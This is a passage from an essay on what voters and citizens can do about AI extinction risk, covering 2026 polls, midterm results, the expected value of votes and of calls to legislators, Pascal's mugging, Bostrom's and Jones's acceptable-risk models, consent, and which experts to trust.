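The commission thought strict building codes and the strengthening of old buildings would save more lives than any forecast. An earthquake that strikes once in 1,200 years has about a 4% chance of happening over 50 years. If it would kill a tenth of the people in a weak building, and a life is valued at $1 million, making that building safe is worth about $4,000 per resident. The owner can do the work whether or not there have been recent tremors.

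## Voters and the public: small influence over a shared risk

People in L'Aquila who lived in weak buildings could reduce their own risk from an earthquake by sleeping in their cars. Someone who reads Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years has no similar way to protect themselves. They can try to influence what governments and AI companies do, but one person's influence is tiny and nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

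### What Americans tell pollsters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with randomly chosen samples. In each one, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021.

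Poll answers about extinction depend heavily on the question. In September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" As Roser reports, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. These answers don't show how likely respondents think extinction is, since someone can reasonably be concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance of it. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth, and 33% called human extinction a "high risk", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The figure was 40% among Democrats and 24% among Republicans.

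The most pessimistic answers come from a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If "likely" means more than an even chance, over a quarter of American voters have a p(doom) well above Hubinger's lower bound. But only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain's title suggests that many who think extinction is likely don't care. They may also feel they can do nothing about it, or not quite believe what they told the pollster.

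Support for action on AI is broader than belief in extinction. In a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 68% of 1,320 adult citizens thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. People could hold either majority view because of jobs or electricity bills, without thinking about extinction.

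### AI in the November midterms

Polls also differ on whether AI affected how people voted in November. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs a Republican polling firm, said AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll called data centers a major factor. These findings are compatible if Buchanan's respondents had to pick one issue from a list while voters in the exit poll rated data centers separately, since those voters could call several issues major factors.

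Election results are hard to interpret too. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records that favoured the AI industry. But Republicans in Congress generally leaned that way on data centers, so the losers may not have been unusual. To show that those records led to any of the defeats, Newsweek would need to compare the losers with Republicans who won in similar districts.

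Campaign spending is a better test, because one network of political committees, funded largely by Anthropic, backed candidates of both parties who favoured AI safety rules. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the Democrats the network backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered much more than AI. Some groups spent money against 11 candidates friendly to the AI industry. All 11 lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

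Voters had a more direct say in 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and went against the industry in 40. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers also helped Democrats win Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside the ballot measures and some local races, and his view fits the evidence better. But he also expects the Democrats' large majorities to pass a strong law on frontier AI early in 2027. If he is right, people who voted because of the cost of living may have changed AI policy without intending to.

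### What one vote is worth

One vote changes an election only if the other votes are tied or nearly so. In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin used forecasts from a week before the 2008 presidential election to estimate the chance that each state would be tied and would decide the national result. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote counted most, and averaged 1 in 60 million across the country.

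Suppose that one candidate for president would remove 1% of a 10% risk that AI kills all 340 million Americans. With a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, a vote for that candidate saves, on average,

1/10,000,000 × 1% × 10% × 340,000,000 = 0.034 lives.

At $10 million per life, that is worth $340,000, the same as the citizen's letter in the earlier example.

The value is much lower in a state where the result is not in doubt, and it also drops if the voter is unsure what the candidate would do. The last column below is for a voter who thinks there is a 60% chance that the candidate would remove 1% of the risk and a 40% chance that they would add the same amount.

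| Chance of deciding the election | Candidate certain to help | Candidate 60% likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $340,000 | $68,000 |
| 1 in 60 million | $57,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 in a billion | $3,400 | $680 |

The chance of a tie in a House race falls quickly as the seat becomes safer. Suppose 300,000 people vote and forecasts of a candidate's vote share typically miss by four percentage points, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the forecast is 50–50, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 30,000. At 60–40 it is about 1 in 700,000, and at 70–30 it is about 1 in 8 billion. But if forecasts typically miss by eight points, the chance at 70–30 is about 1 in 1.4 million. Voters should therefore not be too sure that a seat is safe, especially after an election in which Democrats won Senate seats in Kansas and South Carolina. One voter is more likely to decide a House race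 than a presidential one, but the winner has one vote among 435 and will probably remove a much smaller share of the risk than a president would.

Candidates also differ on other issues. Suppose the one who is better on AI has other policies that would leave each American $1,000 worse off. That is $340 billion across the country, so a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election has an expected cost of $34,000. A voter who is 60% sure that the candidate would help on AI should still choose them, because the expected benefit on AI is $68,000. The break-even point is 55%. Someone who can't tell which candidate would make AI safer should vote on other issues, even if their p(doom) is very high.

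### Is this a Pascal's mugging?

The vote in the example has an overall 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Some people would call any argument that relies on such a small probability a Pascal's mugging. The name comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a short dialogue about it in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to give him a vast number of extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but however small a chance he gives it, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, though they disagree about what.

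A voter has only a tiny chance of making a difference to whether an AI catastrophe happens. Asking voters to act on that chance can therefore resemble a "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands a sacrifice in return for a tiny chance of a huge benefit. People often reply that the probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), is high, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a high p(doom) doesn't make a voter's action more likely to matter. Similarly, if a stranger offered to prevent an AI catastrophe in exchange for your wallet, the offer would be no more believable at a p(doom) of 50% than at 1%.

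A better reply is that the voter's 1 in 10 million comes from polls and past elections, whereas Pascal has no evidence for the mugger's powers. The voter's stakes are also limited to the number of people alive, while the mugger can raise the reward whenever Pascal hesitates. The 1% share of the risk has much weaker support, but it is an ordinary guess about what a president can do.

Small chances also add up when many people face the same choice. If 100,000 people in one of those four states vote the same way, they have roughly a 1% chance of deciding the election, which is not negligible. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. If all 100,000 voters followed his rule, they would stay at home and lose their 1% chance. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit counts ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral arithmetic.

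The objection is more troubling for people who count future generations. If extinction would also prevent 10 million billion future lives, a 1 in 10 billion chance of stopping it is worth a million lives, and even schemes with far worse odds can outweigh any ordinary good deed. Such probabilities are also too small for anyone to know whether an action is more likely to help or to harm. A voter who counts only living people avoids most of this trouble. Voting takes an hour of their time rather than their savings, and they can often find out something about the candidates.

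### Letters, petitions, protests and savings

Contacting a legislator has some of the best evidence behind it. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), a field experiment in Michigan, the political scientists Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which state legislators would receive calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

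Suppose that 100 callers had the same effect on one member of Congress, that this member had a 1 in 200 chance of deciding whether an AI bill passed, and that the law would remove 1% of the risk. Each caller would then remove 6 parts in 100 million of the risk, worth about $20 million in the earlier example. That figure is probably far too high, because an anti-bullying bill has few opponents, while members of Congress who vote on AI hear from well-funded lobbyists on both sides. But even if the calls were only a hundredth as effective, each would be worth about $200,000, which is comparable to a vote in a close state, and a caller doesn't have to wait for an election.

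*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on April 15, 2009. It compared places where it rained that day with places that stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home but has no other obvious connection to politics, so the comparison is almost like a random experiment. In the dry places, more people attended, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. The Tea Party had wealthy backers and plenty of television coverage, so smaller groups can't assume they would do as well. Researchers couldn't repeat the study for AI until rallies on the subject are big enough for rain to make a real difference to turnout.

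It's harder to show that petitions work. Scott Hale, Helen Margetts and Taha Yasseri followed more than 8,000 petitions on the British prime minister's website and found that 94% failed to get the 500 signatures needed for an official reply. A reply doesn't mean policy will change, and a petition that precedes a new law may only reflect existing support for it. Who signs probably matters more than how many people sign. About 1,200 AI company employees asked for ways to pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported them. The same number of people with no ties to the companies would have been unlikely to get that support.

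Refusing to invest in AI companies probably has little effect on them, because someone else can buy the shares. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen concluded that when investors avoid companies on ethical grounds, those companies' cost of raising money changes too little to affect what they do. We can only guess whether customers slow a developer down by cancelling their subscriptions. The few people who work on frontier AI can affect the risk a great deal by changing jobs, but almost no one else can.

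People might still change their savings for their own sake. If the chance of extinction from AI is 10% in each decade, someone who plans to retire in 30 years has about a 73% chance of living until then, counting only the risk from AI. That is a reason to save somewhat less and enjoy somewhat more now, but not to empty a pension, since the person will probably still grow old and need the money.

### How much risk is worth taking?

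Even a voter who could change the risk would have to decide how much of it to accept, because advanced AI may also bring large benefits. Charles Jones, the economist who modelled how much a country should spend on reducing the risk, considered this trade-off in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asked how high a chance of human extinction a person should accept in exchange for AI raising economic growth to 10% a year.

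Jones finds that the highest acceptable risk of extinction depends mostly on how much people value extra money once they are rich. Under log utility, a standard model, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, however rich they are. Such a person would accept a 33% chance of extinction. Economists usually think people are more risk-averse than that. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, all future doublings together can never add more than twice what the first one did. More growth then adds little to a rich person's well-being compared with the life they could lose, so the highest risk they would accept drops to 2% or less.

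If AI would also halve death rates, even a very risk-averse person would accept a risk of catastrophe of about 25%. Jones explains that someone who might die of cancer or of AI cares about the total risk of dying. Voters who all believe Hubinger's 10% estimate could therefore disagree about whether to build advanced AI. A voter with log utility would go ahead, while a more risk-averse voter would refuse unless they expected AI to cure cancer.

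Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a more extreme result by counting years of life instead of money. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, he thinks medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

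(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

The 97% limit depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the same calculation gives a limit of 33%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but most people who want to slow down want to build it later and more safely.

Bostrom therefore asks how long it is worth waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is no more than a few years. Waiting gains little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Long delays make sense mainly when the initial risk is high and progress is moderate. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full use, though he warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good".

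#### Young and old

A simplified version of this model shows how much the best delay depends on age. If a successful launch would bring centuries of extra life, each person should care mainly about the chance of living to see it. Suppose the risk from launching now is 10%. Someone with about 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year, and should want to wait that year if safety work would cut the risk below about 7.7%. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying that year should want to wait only if the risk would fall below about 5.3%. For a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07%, even a cut from 10% to 9.9% would be enough.

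The best launch date for the average person may be years too early for the young and too late for the old. People over 70 could have a selfish reason to vote for an earlier launch, although many of them care more about their grandchildren's lives than about extending their own.

### Gambling with other people's lives

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent, which patients normally give. A surgeon who operated on a whole ward without asking would be committing a crime, even if he was right that the average patient stood to gain. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

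Häggström also doubts the model's assumption about what people want. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000, but this is a guess. The polls above measured whether people were worried, not what risk they would accept for a longer life or a cure for cancer. Pollsters could easily ask about this trade, although the answers to such a strange question might not be very reliable.

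Someone who is dying now could reply that they never consented to a delay. A rule that lets anyone veto superintelligence imposes the ordinary risk of death on people who would rather take the gamble. Giving each of ten laboratories a veto over a useful project creates the same difficulty. But building superintelligence and delaying it aren't quite symmetrical, because many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and a society that waits can still change its mind, though too late for those who die in the meantime.

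Majority rule is an uneasy compromise. If 60% of voters would accept a 33% risk and the other 40% would accept only 2%, a vote on a 10% risk could expose the minority to five times what they are willing to bear. Governments do impose small lethal risks on people who object, for instance by letting planes fly over their houses, but those risks are far below 10%. American voters would also be deciding for the roughly 96% of people at risk who live outside the United States and have no vote there. Including all 8 billion people would raise the calculated value of a vote in a close state from $340,000 to about $8 million.

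Bostrom acknowledges that his model covers only people who are alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Including them could reverse the result, since he has previously argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's long-term survival more likely. He also sets aside unusual considerations, such as whether AI systems could have moral status. Häggström thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for conclusions that politicians may take literally. That seems a little unfair, since the paper's subtitle states its assumption, but he is right that more people will probably hear the 97% figure than the disclaimers.

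### Whom to trust

Most voters can't inspect an AI model or evaluate a paper on alignment. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that people in this position look at how well an expert answers the other side's arguments, how many other experts agree, what credentials the expert has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

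The September warnings from Anthropic are harder to dismiss as self-interested because Jacob Coxon gave up shares. Agreement among the people who gave them is weaker evidence, because colleagues tend to share views. Voters can't use track records to settle who is right about extinction, but they can check whether a company has kept its safety promises.

A precise p(doom) matters little for a vote, just as it matters little for the citizen's letter. Voters have a greater need for good advice on how a candidate or bill would affect the risk. AI researchers know more about the danger than about Congress, so political scientists, lawyers and former regulators may be better guides to this.

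Many Americans don't trust those who make decisions about AI. Only 27% trust businesses to use it responsibly, according to Semafor's report of a Gallup and Bentley University poll, and 39% trust neither party to handle it well, as Labow reports. One alternative is to have a small group of citizens study the question for everyone else, as Cambridge did when it gave nine residents four months to look into recombinant DNA. Members of a similar panel on AI would have no shares to protect or election to win, and they could question experts from both sides at length. Unlike the Cambridge board, they would need to see evidence that companies usually keep secret.
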